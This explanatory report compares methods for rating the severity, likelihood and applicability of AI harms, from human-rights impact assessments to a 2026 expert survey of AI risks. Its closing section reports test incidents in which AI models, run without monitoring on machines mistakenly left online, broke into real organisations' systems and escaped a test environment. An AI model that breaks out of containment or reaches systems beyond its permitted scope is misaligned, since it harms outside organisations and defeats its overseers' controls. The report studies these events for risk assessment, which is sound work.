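A table can also treat the two ratings it combines differently. In the second table above, a harm of Medium gravity that takes Low effort to overcome has Medium severity, while a harm of Low gravity that takes Medium effort has Low severity. Multiplication could not distinguish these harms, because with Low as 1 and Medium as 2, both products are 2. The designer may have a good reason to distinguish them, such as the view that even a brief denial of a right is worse than a tedious correction of a trivial mistake.

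The tables still involve arbitrary choices, since another designer could fill in the cells differently. In each of the three tables, more than one pair of ratings can give the same result, so the four original ratings should stay in the record.

### Why each right keeps its own level

The last table gives a level for one right. The assessor repeats the procedure for the other rights and does not combine the results. Mantelero and colleagues contrast this with cybersecurity, where an overall level is possible. For example, they argue that a system with a small effect on data protection and a large effect on freedom of expression does not have a medium effect overall, because one right cannot compensate for another.

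The legal reason is that each right protects something different, and a person is entitled to all of them. If a system wrongly silences someone, storing their data securely does not make up for it. The harm and the benefit also often affect different people.

Adding the ratings for different rights would also cause practical problems. Suppose Low counts as 1, Medium as 2 and High as 3, and a system is rated Medium for data protection and High for freedom of expression, a total of 5. The deployer could reduce the total to 4 by encrypting its records, even if the system kept deleting lawful posts. The total also depends on how finely the assessor divides the rights. Privacy and data protection overlap, so listing both could count much of the same harm twice.

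Giving each right its own level makes it harder to decide what to do first. A city that rates three rights High has no ranking among them, and a measure that protects one right may harm another. For example, checking whether the benefit system discriminates may require sensitive data about claimants. Someone then has to weigh the two rights and give reasons. The levels also don't show whether interfering with a right is justified. In the video surveillance example, the cameras may restrict privacy and freedom of assembly equally in both areas, but only one area has enough crime to justify them.

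Another limit is that the method rates probability and exposure separately for each right, but not for each harm to that right. A cancer-detection tool might delay thousands of diagnoses of harmless conditions by a week and miss a few tumours, and both harms concern the right to health. If the assessor gives that right a single set of ratings, they may combine the exposure of the first harm with the gravity of the second, which overstates the risk, or choose a middling gravity that fits neither. It would be better to rate the two harms separately and report the higher risk level for the right.

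### Grave harm to a few people

Including exposure in the calculation can give a harm a lower priority just because it affects few people. Suppose the city's system improves and the likelihood for the 200 claimants falls to Medium. Low exposure then makes the impact estimate Low, which combines with High severity to give a Medium priority. If 8,000 claimants had irregular work, both exposure and priority would be High. But each claimant would have the same chance of losing the same benefit in both cases. This makes it hard to justify protecting the 200 claimants' right less urgently, especially since human-rights assessment usually treats severity as the dominant factor.

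The method's structure partly answers this objection. Exposure enters only the impact estimate, so the group's small size does not lower the ratings for gravity or effort. The record still shows a High severity, and an official can act on that even if the priority is Medium. Each right is also rated separately, so low ratings for other rights cannot lower the priority further.

A stronger reply is to rate exposure within the groups the assessor identified in the first phase. If the assessor treats claimants with irregular work as a separate population, all 200 are exposed and the priority is High again. This suits discrimination particularly well, since the complaint is that the system treats one group worse than others. But it works only if the assessor chooses the groups before rating exposure. An assessor who defines them afterwards can give almost any hazard a High exposure by counting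 only the people it can reach.

Such a choice also depends on knowing that the group exists. If nobody at the city has noticed that people with irregular work are missing from the training data, the wrong refusals of their claims are counted only in an average for all claimants, where 50 mistakes among 10,000 people look like a good result.

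## The HUDERIA proposal: severity and the people affected

In Mantelero's method, a trained assessor rates how grave a harm would be. The Human Rights, Democracy and the Rule of Law Impact Assessment (HUDERIA), the Council of Europe's method for assessing AI systems, also provides for asking the people who might suffer the harm. The Council is a human-rights organisation separate from the European Union. It asked the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for data science and AI, to draft the original proposal. *Human Rights, Democracy, and the Rule of Law Assurance Framework for AI* (Leslie, Burr and colleagues, 2021) sets out that draft, which the institute submitted in September 2021.

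The Council has since adopted a looser version. Its Committee on Artificial Intelligence adopted the general methodology in November 2024 and announced in *HUDERIA* (2024) that practical tools would follow in 2025. In November 2025 the committee adopted the tools for the first stage, mainly lists of risk factors and areas of concern, and the Council's Committee of Ministers approved them in February 2026. When the Council published the *HUDERIA Methodology and Model* (2026) that April, it had not yet developed the tools for involving stakeholders.

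The adopted method has no legal force, so states that join the Council's treaty on AI may use it, adapt it or choose something else. Assessors who use it consider how serious a harm is, how many people it affects, how reversible it is and how probable it is. Unlike the Turing proposal, the adopted method has no formula for combining these factors.

### The risk index number

The project team begins with a questionnaire. Its first part covers circumstances such as the sector, the data and the law, and a team that has not established a legal basis for its system should stop there. The second part lists 20 possible harms, from humiliation to interference with elections. The team rates the gravity and likelihood of each, and takes the number of people affected from an earlier answer:

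| Score | Gravity | Likelihood |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | Catastrophic | Very likely |
| 3 | Critical | Likely |
| 2 | Serious | Possible |
| 1 | Moderate or minor | Unlikely |

| Score | People affected |
|---|---|
| 2 | Over 1,000,000 |
| 1.5 | 100,001 to 1,000,000 |
| 1 | 10,001 to 100,000 |
| 0.5 | 1 to 10,000 |

The calculation has two steps:

*Severity potential* = gravity + people affected

*Risk index number* = severity potential + likelihood

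A result of up to 5 is Low, 5.5 to 6 is Moderate, 6.5 to 7.5 is High, and 8 or more is Very High.

The invented city uses an AI system to decide on housing benefit for 10,000 claimants. At this stage the team rates gravity for the worst case, in which a wrongly refused claimant loses their home. It rates this Critical, the level for significant and enduring damage, which scores 3. The 10,000 claimants add 0.5, so the severity potential is 3.5. The team considers wrong refusals Likely, which adds 3 and brings the risk index number to 6.5, or High. At that level, Leslie and colleagues recommend involving stakeholders extensively throughout the project.

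A national system with ten million claimants would score 2 for people affected, which would raise the index to 8, or Very High. HUDERIA's index reflects the difference in size because it is based on the number of people affected, whereas Mantelero's exposure rating is based on a share.

The HUDERIA proposal counts everyone the system could affect, not just the people a particular harm could reach, so all 20 harms get the same score for people affected. If the calculation used only the 200,000 claimants with irregular work in the national system, the index would be 7.5, one level lower. The bands for the number of people affected are also too wide to distinguish ten people from 10,000.

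Leslie and colleagues add the scores because they regard the levels as approximately logarithmic, like those in the hospital example, but the steps don't fit a single logarithmic scale. Each band of people is roughly ten times larger than the one below and adds half a point, so a whole point would have to stand for a factor of 100. Unlikely and Very Likely are three points apart, which would be a factor of a million, so "Unlikely" would mean a probability of at most one in a million. The half-point steps make more sense as a decision about how much the number of people affected should count. Leslie and colleagues describe gravity and likelihood as essential, and the number of people as a supplementary weight.

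The proposal contains an error at one of its thresholds. According to the text, a Serious harm that is Likely and affects up to 10,000 people is a High risk. But its score is 2 + 0.5 + 3 = 5.5, which the proposal's own table classifies as Moderate. The difference matters because a Moderate result allows a team to concentrate on selected risks after consulting experts and stakeholders.

### Why likelihood counts early and matters less later

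If the city improves its system until wrong refusals are Unlikely, the index for losing a home falls to 3 + 0.5 + 1 = 4.5, or Low. The system also keeps asking claimants for documents they have already sent, a minor harm that is Very Likely. The index for this harm is 1 + 0.5 + 4 = 5.5, or Moderate, so it now ranks above the loss of a home. The proposal is meant to give severity more weight than likelihood, and severity potential does have the wider range, but one point of gravity adds as much to the index as one point of likelihood.

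This does limited damage at the scoping stage, where the index only helps the team decide how much investigation and consultation the project needs. Likelihood belongs in that decision, because a team that fully investigated every conceivable harm would have little time for the probable ones. But if the city used the same index to decide what to fix first, it would start with the document requests.

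In the later impact assessment, Leslie and colleagues therefore leave likelihood out of the ranking, or consider it only after severity has determined the measures. They follow the United Nations Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights, which say that a company that cannot deal with every harm at once should begin with the most severe ones and those that delay would make irreversible. By this stage the team has to address all the harms it has identified and is only deciding their order. For example, a claimant who has already lost a home gains little if the harm is remedied next year, so that harm should be addressed before the document requests, which can wait.

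Another reason for the change is moral. Multiplying or adding likelihood allows enough small inconveniences to outweigh the ruin of a few people, and Leslie and colleagues reject reducing human-rights risks to a cost-benefit calculation.

Like the hospital's override, a ranking by severity alone ignores good estimates of likelihood as well as bad ones. Using likelihood as a secondary consideration helps only where two harms are about equally severe. In principle the team must address every harm, whatever its rank, but a city with money for only one measure this year will leave the others undone.

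The Council of Europe has given likelihood a larger role. Its version bases priorities on the "relative probability and severity" of the harms and allows an assessment to end after scoping if the harms are "insignificant or unlikely". Taken literally, this would let the city stop even though its system could make people lose their homes, as long as that was unlikely. The Turing proposal is stricter about low likelihoods. If a harm is Unlikely but its index is still Moderate or higher, the team should have experts and stakeholders confirm that the likelihood is low. In the city, this check would apply to an Unlikely Catastrophic harm, which scores 5.5, but not to the unlikely loss of a home, which is a Critical harm and scores 4.5.

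### "Not applicable" and "unsure"

A team may choose "not applicable" only if it can claim with certainty that the harm does not apply to its system. This answer has a likelihood score of 0 and gets no index. Any method that adds scores needs an explicit check like this.

A team that answers "unsure" also gets no index number, but it has to find out the answer, with help from experts and stakeholders where appropriate, before taking any further steps in the project. It then returns to the questionnaire and revises it. Under NIST's relevance scale, by contrast, a threat with weak evidence can drop out of the assessment.

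The rule that an "unsure" answer halts the project is sensible, but it gives a hurried team a reason to answer "not applicable" instead. That answer lets the project continue, and the questionnaire has no field for explaining why a harm doesn't apply. The summary report includes an instruction for each "unsure" answer but nothing for "not applicable", so its readers would not notice a careless exclusion.

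The later impact assessment lets the team correct this. It takes up all 20 harms again, including those the team excluded, and rephrases each as an open question. Participants consider how, if at all, the system could humiliate people, rather than rating the statement that it could. They also consider what harms are missing from the list. Affected people can take part, so a claimant could explain how a harm arises that the team had thought impossible. The questionnaire's applicability gate is therefore provisional, at least for projects that go on to the full assessment.

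### How affected people help to judge severity

Before the impact assessment, the team works out who could be affected, who is most vulnerable and who has the least influence. Team members compare their own backgrounds with those of the affected people to see which viewpoints are missing. They then choose how much influence to offer from the proposal's four levels: informing people, consulting them, working with them as partners, or empowering them to make decisions. The method has to match the level, so a team that has promised a partnership can't run a survey instead. The team can use a newsletter to inform people, a survey to consult them, a focus group to support a partnership, or a citizens' jury to empower them.

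The team and the affected people consider severity in three parts, which the proposal calls scale, scope and remediability (the Council now says "reversibility"). In the housing example, they might reach these answers:

| Part of severity | What they consider | Possible answer |
|---|---|---|
| Scale | How grave the harm is, and who would suffer most | Families without savings could lose their homes |
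| Scope | How many people the harm reaches, in which groups, and for how long | About 50 people a year, a quarter of the claimants with irregular work |
| Reversibility | How much effort it takes to restore people to their earlier situation | An appeal restores the benefit but not the home |

For scale, the participants use the same four gravity levels as before, but they now judge how grave the harm would be in its setting instead of assuming the worst case. For scope, they estimate how many people the particular harm would affect instead of using the total number affected by the system.

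Leslie and colleagues also look for effects beyond the system's own users. They describe a discriminatory medical model that causes its victims' wider community to lose trust in the health service. People the model never assessed might then avoid doctors for years.

Reversibility is the best example of what affected people can contribute. The city's team may know that an appeal takes five months and restores the full benefit, and so choose Medium, the level for harms that people overcome despite some difficulties. A claimant may choose Low, which means serious difficulties and lasting effects, because she knows something the project's files would not contain, that local landlords begin evictions after two months of missed rent.

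The proposal relies on discussion to resolve such differences. The team and the affected people compare their answers and write a plan together, giving reasons for the order of the measures. They should prefer avoiding a harm to reducing it, and should not treat compensation as a substitute for either. This avoids the choice between a mean and a maximum rating, but it doesn't settle who prevails if the two sides still disagree. In practice, that depends on how much influence the team chose earlier to give the affected people. For example, a citizens' jury with power to decide can insist on Low, but a survey gives claimants no such power.

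The Council's version keeps the three parts of severity but lets whoever carries out the assessment decide whether to involve stakeholders. A city could follow it and rely entirely on its own team's view of how severe an eviction would be.

### One scale for relevance and importance

The ethical matrix from the European project ETAPAS is much quicker. It is meant for public bodies considering a disruptive technology such as AI. In the procedure described in Interoperable Europe's *Ethical Matrix* (2023), eight to ten team members from different disciplines spend half an hour rating how strongly the technology would affect ethical principles such as privacy, safety and accountability. Each member rates every principle separately for each stakeholder group, from 1 ("not relevant") to 5 ("critical").

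The scale combines applicability with importance, which distorts the averages. Suppose a principle is critical for citizens and not relevant to the other four groups. Its ratings are 5, 1, 1, 1 and 1, with a mean of 1.8. A principle with a low impact on every group has a mean of 2 and ranks higher, because the four groups that the first principle doesn't concern lower its mean. If the team left those four cells blank, the mean would be 5, but a principle that mattered to only one group could then outrank one that mattered greatly to all. Rating applicability and importance separately would let the team see both.

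The level descriptions also mix in likelihood. At level 3 the technology "might" have some impact, at level 4 it "will certainly" affect the principle, and at level 5 the effect is significant and needs immediate attention. A disaster that might happen therefore fits both level 3 and level 5.

The matrix is supposed to reflect the stakeholders' perspective, but the team members fill it in from their own. In the published example, one member rates responsibility and accountability as "not relevant" to citizens and gives them a 4 for the official who owns the project. A citizen trying to find out who refused their housing benefit would probably consider both relevant.

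If the members' ratings are similar, the coordinator takes their geometric mean for each cell, which gives low ratings more weight than an ordinary mean. For ratings of 1 and 5, the geometric mean is about 2.2, while the ordinary mean is 3. If the ratings vary significantly, the team discusses them and agrees on a final score. The coordinator then ranks the principles by their ordinary mean across the stakeholder groups. The ranking is best used to decide which principles to examine first. Interoperable Europe warns against discarding the lowest-ranked ones, because factors the team overlooked may change their importance.

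### Severity from incident records

*AI Harmonics* (2025) starts with harm that has already occurred. It uses data from the AIAAIC Repository, an open database of incidents and controversies involving AI, algorithms and automation, in which human annotators label the harms. The framework is meant to use the judgements of affected users, community representatives and experts in the same way.

The researchers use only the order of the severity levels, because exact scores are unreliable. They cite earlier work on another collection, the AI Incident Database, whose curators often rated the severity of the same incident differently. To measure how unevenly each type of harm is distributed, they adapt the Gini coefficient, which is best known as a measure of a country's income inequality.

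Political and physical harms were the most concentrated, and the researchers conclude that these need the most urgent attention. Concentration alone is a weak reason for urgency, since a harm can be unevenly distributed without being grave. The researchers also argue more directly that political harms erode public trust and physical harms can threaten lives.

They also report that the ranking stayed stable when they changed the order of the severity levels or introduced errors into the labels. This suggests that careless annotation would have little effect on the ranking. But if changing the order of severity hardly changes the ranking, it also matters less whose order is used, which weakens the claim that the framework adapts to stakeholders.

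The researchers' measure correlates strongly with an older one, the Criticality Index, but this is weaker confirmation than they suggest. They state that each measure is a linear transformation of the other when both use the same ordered ratings, so the correlation follows from the algebra and would be just as strong if both measures were misleading.

Incident records can reveal harms that a project team hadn't imagined, but they cover only the harms that somebody noticed and reported. They also don't show how often people used the systems without harm, so the number of incidents doesn't give the likelihood of harm. The city could best use them as examples to show claimants before asking how severe a wrong refusal would be.

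### Who should judge severity

There are two reasons to let affected people judge severity, and each justifies a different amount of influence. The first is that they know more about the harm. *AI Harmonics* mentions a Dutch case in which the authorities wrongly determined that thousands of families had committed childcare benefit fraud. An official might see only money to be repaid, but the families also suffered unequal treatment. The United Nations human rights office, which Leslie and colleagues quote, points out that scale, scope and reversibility can differ between groups. If knowledge were the only reason, it would be enough to interview a few claimants and let the team decide.

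The other reason is fairness. Affected people bear the harm, often without having chosen the system or gaining much from it. This supports giving them a share in the decision, even if an expert could describe the harm equally well or better information about claimants were available.

Affected people need less technical knowledge to rate severity than people often think, because they rate the harm as if it had already happened. A claimant doesn't need to understand training data to say what five months without housing benefit would do to their family. Technical knowledge matters much more for likelihood, which is a good reason to ask different people about severity and likelihood.

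The worry is more serious for harms that people cannot easily see, such as the later misuse of leaked data. For these, Leslie and colleagues recommend explaining the relevant rights first, giving people access to independent legal and technical advice, and returning after they have had time to talk among themselves. This takes far longer than the half hour needed for the ETAPAS matrix, and a small project may not have the resources for it.

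People may also exaggerate. If the city fixes the highest-rated hazard first, claimants have a reason to give their own problem the top rating whatever they think, and under a maximum rule one such rating is enough. The city could ask for specifics instead of a number, such as how long somebody could pay the rent without the benefit, and work out the level from the answers. It could also give each group a fixed number of points to divide among the hazards, so that raising one rating means lowering another. But a group that expects others to support the eviction hazard can still put its own points on other hazards.

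But the project team also has an incentive to understate the harm, because a low rating saves it work, as it did on the Australian pilot form. Leaving out the claimants because they might exaggerate would leave only the ratings of the team, which is the group most likely to understate the harm. It is better to hear both sides and ask each for reasons that the other can check.

The hardest problem is that some affected people will be absent. If the city draws a citizens' jury of 24 at random from its 10,000 claimants, there is a 62 per cent chance that it will include none of the 200 with irregular work. Such a jury could represent claimants as a whole well and still know nothing about the system's worst mistakes. Even a focus group that includes one of the 200 may not help much, because more powerful members can dominate the discussion.

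The city should therefore recruit from this group deliberately. Leslie and colleagues suggest finding overlooked groups by asking the first participants who else might be affected, then asking the people they name the same question. They also suggest paying people for their time, providing childcare and transport, and holding meetings when people can attend. A fixed weekday meeting could exclude claimants with unpredictable shifts, whom the city is trying to recruit.

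Some people, such as a claimant hiding from a violent former partner, can't take part safely. An organisation can speak for them, but the city should check whether it represents them. A tenants' association, for example, may know a lot about evictions but have hardly any members with irregular work.

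## The 2026 expert survey of 24 AI risks: likelihood, severity and vulnerability

Most of the methods described so far assess one system at a time. For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) asked 272 experts from 37 countries to estimate how much harm AI might do worldwide over five years. The core team works at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) and the University of Queensland. The survey's 24 risks, which include discrimination, fraud and environmental harm, come from the MIT AI Risk Repository, which sorts 1,725 risks from 74 earlier frameworks.

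### How the experts answered

Saeri and colleagues used the *Delphi method*, in which experts answer anonymously, read one another's answers and reasons, and can then change their answers. The survey had three rounds, in September, October and November 2025, and 214 experts completed all of them. Participants needed at least two years of relevant work or three substantial research contributions. They estimated harm only for risks they said they knew about, so the number of raters ranged from 34 for environmental harm to 163 for a lack of transparency in AI systems.

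The experts considered two scenarios. Under *business as usual*, organisations and governments continue existing practices but add no further measures against AI risks. This resembles inherent risk in the Australian tool, which is the level of risk before any new controls. Under *pragmatic mitigations*, organisations and governments make "pragmatic and cost-effective efforts" to address the risks. The researchers deliberately kept this description short, so one expert may have imagined voluntary testing and another a strict licensing law.

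For each risk and scenario, experts divided 100 points among five levels of harm. MIT FutureTech, the MIT group behind the study, reproduces the question, which was how likely each level was to occur between 2025 and 2030. Two of the scale's ten kinds of harm had these definitions:

| Level | Physical harm | Financial loss |
|---|---|---|
| 1 Negligible | None to minor injuries | Under $10,000 |
| 2 Minor | Moderate to severe injuries, no deaths | $10,000 to $1 million |
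| 3 Substantial | 1 to 99 casualties | $1 million to $100 million |
| 4 Severe | Mass casualties, up to 1 million deaths | $100 million to $10 billion |
| 5 Catastrophic | More than 1 million deaths | $100 billion or more |

The other eight kinds of harm include damage to privacy, the environment and democracy. If a risk could cause several kinds, experts were to use the highest level that any of those harms reached.

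The severity scale has no level for a loss of $50 billion. The researchers originally set the catastrophic threshold at $10 billion, but test participants found this too low because some risks already cause more damage than that every year. The researchers raised it to $100 billion, which left a gap between Severe and Catastrophic.

### Two figures from one set of answers

One expert gave discrimination 70 points for Substantial and 30 for Severe under business as usual. The *expected severity* is the average level, weighted by the points: 0.7 × 3 + 0.3 × 4 = 3.3. This expert's probability of catastrophic harm is zero. With an ordinary matrix, the expert would have had to choose one severity level, probably Substantial, and the 30 per cent chance of Severe harm would not have been recorded.

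For the panel as a whole, the researchers average the experts' answers. *Dangerous capabilities*, meaning abilities such as deception or weapons design that could lead to mass harm, have an expected severity of 3.49 and a 21.5 per cent probability of catastrophic harm. *Competitive dynamics*, a race that leads developers to release unsafe systems, also have an expected severity of 3.49, but a catastrophic probability of only 16.6 per cent. The distributions below show how this can happen. They are fictional except for the catastrophic row and the expected severities, which match the published results:

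| Level | Dangerous capabilities (per cent) | Competitive dynamics (per cent) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 Negligible | 4.5 | 4.8 |
| 2 Minor | 15 | 11.6 |
| 3 Substantial | 29 | 30 |
| 4 Severe | 30 | 37 |
| 5 Catastrophic | 21.5 | 16.6 |
| Expected severity | 3.49 | 3.49 |

Expected severity understates the importance of the worst outcomes, because each level stands for losses about a hundred times larger than the level below. If all the harm were financial, a 21.5 per cent chance of losing at least $100 billion would mean an expected loss of at least $21.5 billion. That is more than twice the top of the Severe range, yet the expected severity of 3.49 lies about halfway between Substantial and Severe. The expert's answer on discrimination has an expected severity of 3.3 and corresponds to an expected loss of at most about $3.1 billion, smaller by a factor of at least seven. The catastrophic probability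 is the better guide for anyone mainly concerned with the largest losses.

Expected severity also differs from severity as defined at the start of this report, which assumes that the harm has happened. Expected severity already includes likelihood and, for the world as a whole, applicability, so it is closer to a measure of priority. For example, an expert who thinks a terrible event is very unlikely will give most of the points to Negligible, which makes the expected severity low.

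This makes one of the study's charts easy to misread. The MIT AI Risk Repository's *Severity × Likelihood Scatterplot* looks like a risk matrix, with expected severity on one axis and the likelihood of significant harm on the other. But both values come from the same 100 points, so if experts moved points from Minor to Catastrophic, the risk would move along both axes. Multiplying the two values would count the same likelihood twice, as in the hospital example.

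### Eighteen risks at 10 per cent or more

Under business as usual, the panel gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10 per cent chance of catastrophic harm within five years. These are the five with the highest expected severity:

| Risk | Expected severity | Catastrophic harm, business as usual (95 per cent interval) | Catastrophic harm, pragmatic mitigations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 3.49 | 21.5% (16.9 to 26.4) | 12% |
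| Competitive dynamics | 3.49 | 16.6% (12.0 to 21.6) | 7% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 3.49 | 21.0% (15.1 to 27.5) | 12% |
| Centralisation of power | 3.47 | 18.0% (12.1 to 24.8) | 11% |
| False information | 3.44 | 12.8% (8.9 to 18.1) | 5 to 10% |

In the survey, a million deaths, a loss of $100 billion, or the worldwide collapse of democracy or privacy would count as "catastrophic". Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that these outcomes may not be equally bad, and suggest that permanent authoritarian rule might be closer in severity to 100 million deaths than to one million.

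The financial threshold is also easier to reach if experts add up losses over the five years, because $20 billion a year is then enough. One panel member wrote that it would be hard for pragmatic measures to keep the cost of discrimination below that amount. The survey question doesn't specify whether to add up losses or imagine a single disaster, so two experts who expected the same future could have answered differently.

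Each expert could spread points across all the severity levels, and the percentages are the averages of the resulting probabilities. The MIT AI Risk Repository's *Severity Rankings* instead describes its bars as the percentage of experts "who chose Catastrophic". This wrongly implies that about a fifth of the panel expected a catastrophe from dangerous capabilities and the rest did not.

The intervals in the table show uncertainty about the average answer, and individual answers varied much more. If about 100 of the 120 experts on dangerous capabilities answered, the interval implies a standard deviation of about 24 percentage points. A panel in which three quarters of the experts answered 8 per cent and one quarter answered 62 per cent would have about the same average and spread, though no one in it would hold the average view. Saeri and colleagues report that experts disagreed most about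 the probability of catastrophe, especially for risks without historical precedents, such as dangerous capabilities and the centralisation of power.

Expected severity fell for every risk under pragmatic mitigations, by between 0.36 and 0.53 points. The panel still gave all 24 risks at least a 5 per cent chance of catastrophic harm, and five stayed above 10 per cent: the three in the table, environmental harm (12 per cent), and inequality and unemployment (11 per cent). The estimate for competitive dynamics fell further than most, from 16.6 to 7 per cent. Experts may consider a race between developers easier to address, but the researchers note that risks with higher initial ratings also had more room to fall. The difference between the scenarios therefore doesn't show which measures work or where government spending would help most.

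### Vulnerability of groups and sectors

The experts also rated how vulnerable seven groups and 14 sectors of the economy are to each risk, on a scale from 1 (not at all) to 5 (extremely). Saeri and colleagues define vulnerability as a combination of *exposure* and *sensitivity*. Exposure is how much people, operations and assets interact with AI or depend on it, and sensitivity is how much harm they would suffer if the hazard occurred. Disaster research usually treats exposure as separate from vulnerability.

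The experts rated AI users and the people its decisions affect as the most vulnerable groups, with median ratings of 4 or 5 for nearly all risks. Developers typically got 3 or 4, since they face lawsuits and damaged reputations but less of the direct harm. Companies that supply computing power and data mostly got 2. The experts separately rated governance bodies, such as regulators, and developers of general-purpose AI as most responsible for addressing the risks.

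Information, finance and national security are the most vulnerable sectors overall:

| Sector | Vulnerability | Main hazards |
|---|---|---|
| Information, including media and telecommunications | 4 to 5 | Disinformation, loss of privacy |
| National security | 4 to 5 | Dangerous capabilities, weapons and cyberattacks |
| Finance and insurance | Similarly high | Fraud, attacks on AI systems, system failures |
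| Health care | 4 | Loss of privacy, discrimination, overreliance on AI |
| Accommodation and food, arts, agriculture and manufacturing | 2 to 3 | Discrimination, job losses |

The experts agreed more about extreme ratings than about middling ones. Saeri and colleagues count a rating as a consensus if at least 90 per cent of the answers are within one point of the median and most are equal to it. For the vulnerability of groups, 81 per cent of ratings with a median of 5 met this standard, but only 14 per cent of those with a median of 3 did. A median of 3 may therefore reflect disagreement between experts who consider a group safe and experts who consider it highly vulnerable.

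### A first guide to applicability

MIT AI Risk Repository's *Vulnerability* presents the sector ratings as help for somebody in health care who wants to know which AI risks to focus on. The hospital with the appointment assistant could begin with the three hazards listed for its sector and check each against what the assistant does:

| Hazard | What the hospital checks | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Loss of privacy | Whether the assistant opens patient records | Applies to 30 per cent of messages |
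| Overreliance | Whether patients trust it with urgent symptoms | Applies to 2 per cent of messages |
| Discrimination | Whether it serves some patients worse, such as those who write in a second language | Unknown until the hospital tests it |

The sector ratings are a useful start. The hospital's original list included disclosures and missed symptoms but not discrimination, which the ratings would have added. The ratings would not have revealed double bookings, which are too specific for a list of 24 broad risks.

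The ratings cannot show whether a hazard applies to a particular project, because a sector contains many different uses of AI. If the same hospital used AI to predict how many clean sheets it needs from past laundry totals alone, the program would have no patient data to disclose, so loss of privacy would not apply despite the sector's rating of 4. A hotel belongs to a sector with low ratings, but if its booking assistant stores scans of guests' passports, the privacy hazard applies as fully as it does to a hospital system that holds patient data.

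Some ratings also concern other people's AI. Banks, for example, are vulnerable to fraud partly because criminals can use AI to imitate customers. A bank that used no AI would be vulnerable too, so this vulnerability is little help in judging whether the bank's own tool for summarising reports could enable fraud. The bank should address the threat in its general security assessment.

A rating of 4 also cannot replace the share *a* in the hospital formula, because it doesn't mean that a hazard touches 80 per cent of a sector's work. It might reflect extensive use of AI with moderate harm, or limited use with severe harm. An assessor who used it as applicability and then rated severity separately would count some of the severity twice. The experts rated groups and sectors separately, so the results contain no rating for patients as distinct from hospital managers.

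The ratings are therefore best used to set the order of review, starting with the highly rated hazards. The hospital still needs to check each hazard against its own project before marking it "not applicable", even if the sector rating is 1. The ratings may not narrow the list much, since the MIT AI Risk Repository's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence* reports that many sectors face overlapping risks.

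### Who the experts were

The researchers recruited experts in four ways and could track responses for two of them. They invited 826 people in those two ways, and 163 completed the survey. Others nominated themselves. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that people who worry about AI may be more likely to take part. If the experts who answered 62 per cent in the fictional panel had been twice as likely to take part as those who answered 8 per cent, the average among all experts would be about 16 per cent instead of 21.5.

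Letting experts rate only the risks they know about makes the ratings better informed but adds another selection effect, since people often specialise in what worries them. All the experts also chose three top concerns from the full list, and overreliance on AI ranked eighth in those choices but only twentieth by expected severity. The researchers suggest that people may judge risks outside their field by their prominence, or that the severity scale leaves out something the experts care about. The panel was also 79 per cent North American or European, so its average may not represent the places where AI's effects differ most from those in rich countries.

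Subject experts are not necessarily good forecasters, and earlier research found that they often give extreme outcomes much higher probabilities than people with a record of accurate predictions do. Saeri and colleagues say that their results agree with forecasting platforms "within an order of magnitude", but that allows for nearly a tenfold difference. If all the estimates were ten times too high, 21.5 per cent would become about 2 per cent, and none of the 18 risks would reach 10 per cent. Forecasters in two tournaments put the probability of catastrophe by 2030 at only 0.01 to 0.35 per cent, although at least one tournament defined catastrophe far more strictly, as about 800 million deaths.

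The researchers argue that a 10 per cent chance of catastrophe over five years would be intolerable under many risk frameworks. They also describe their percentages as summaries of belief, not calibrated frequencies, and the 10 per cent threshold as a convenient reference level. The case for action doesn't depend on that threshold, because even a 1 per cent chance of a million deaths means 10,000 expected deaths. The order of the risks is less certain, because the top three have the same expected severity to two decimal places and the intervals for their probabilities of catastrophe overlap.

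### Overlaps and missing outcomes

The 24 risks overlap. An AI system that helped someone make a biological weapon could count under both dangerous capabilities and weapons. Competitive dynamics are mainly a cause of other hazards, since a rushed developer may release a system that leaks data or produces false information. Adding the probabilities would therefore count some catastrophes more than once.

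The overlap also means that the 18 figures don't give the chance of at least one catastrophe. If the 18 risks were independent and each had a 10 per cent chance, the chance of at least one would be 1 − 0.9¹⁸, or about 85 per cent. If they were different descriptions of the same possible events, it could be as low as 21.5 per cent, the highest single figure in the table. Saeri and colleagues did not estimate the overall chance, and they warn readers not to infer that it is high.

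Each category combines very different hazards. "Weapons and cyberattacks" covers both national programmes for autonomous weapons and a lone criminal with an ordinary chatbot, so its rating may fit neither. AI welfare, the possibility that AI systems can suffer, fits the survey worst, because the severity scale covers no harm to AI systems. The researchers leave it out of their main charts and advise against taking its low ratings to mean that it is unimportant.

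Nobody can yet check the estimates against outcomes, because the five-year period runs until September 2030. Even then, one outcome will be weak evidence of whether an estimate was accurate, since a 20 per cent chance is consistent with a catastrophe either happening or not. Forecasters are normally judged on many predictions together, for example by whether about a fifth of the events they rated at 20 per cent occurred. The survey's 24 risks overlap, so they provide few independent tests of the estimates.

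Smaller harms will provide evidence sooner, but the records are poor. According to material on NIST's website, which sorts cases from the AI Incident Database into the same 24 categories, most incidents of harm from AI go unreported. Saeri and colleagues propose repeating the survey as AI develops. This would show whether experts change their minds, but even if they all moved in the same direction, they could still be wrong.

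## When "not applicable" is wrong: AI evaluations that reached real systems

Developers usually test an AI model's hacking skills on computers with no internet connection, so that an attack cannot reach anyone's real systems. On 30 July 2026 Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, disclosed that some of its tests had run with internet access by mistake and that its models had broken into the systems of three real organisations.

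### What the isolation was supposed to exclude

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes the tests as capture-the-flag exercises. The model gets a fictional scenario and has to break into another machine to retrieve secret information. The results help Anthropic design safeguards before it releases the model.

The isolation was meant to prevent attacks on outsiders, because an attack harms nobody if the model can reach only fictional machines. With that protection in place, Anthropic ran the models without the monitoring and *classifiers* (programs that detect and block misuse) that protect its public products, so that it could measure what the models could do. The instructions also didn't limit where a model could look for the secret. Both choices are reasonable in an isolated environment, but they left little else to protect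 outsiders if the isolation failed.

An outside company, Irregular, provided the test environments. Because of a misunderstanding between the two companies, the machines had a live internet connection, although the models had been told in their instructions that there was none. In six test runs, three different models gained access to real systems. The most serious incident exposed several hundred rows of an organisation's production data.

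On 21 July, OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped from an isolated test environment and entered the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Anthropic looked for similar incidents only because of this disclosure. On 23 July it stopped all its cyber evaluations and began to review 141,006 of its own runs, and it identified the three incidents the next day. The first two affected organisations it reached had not noticed anything.

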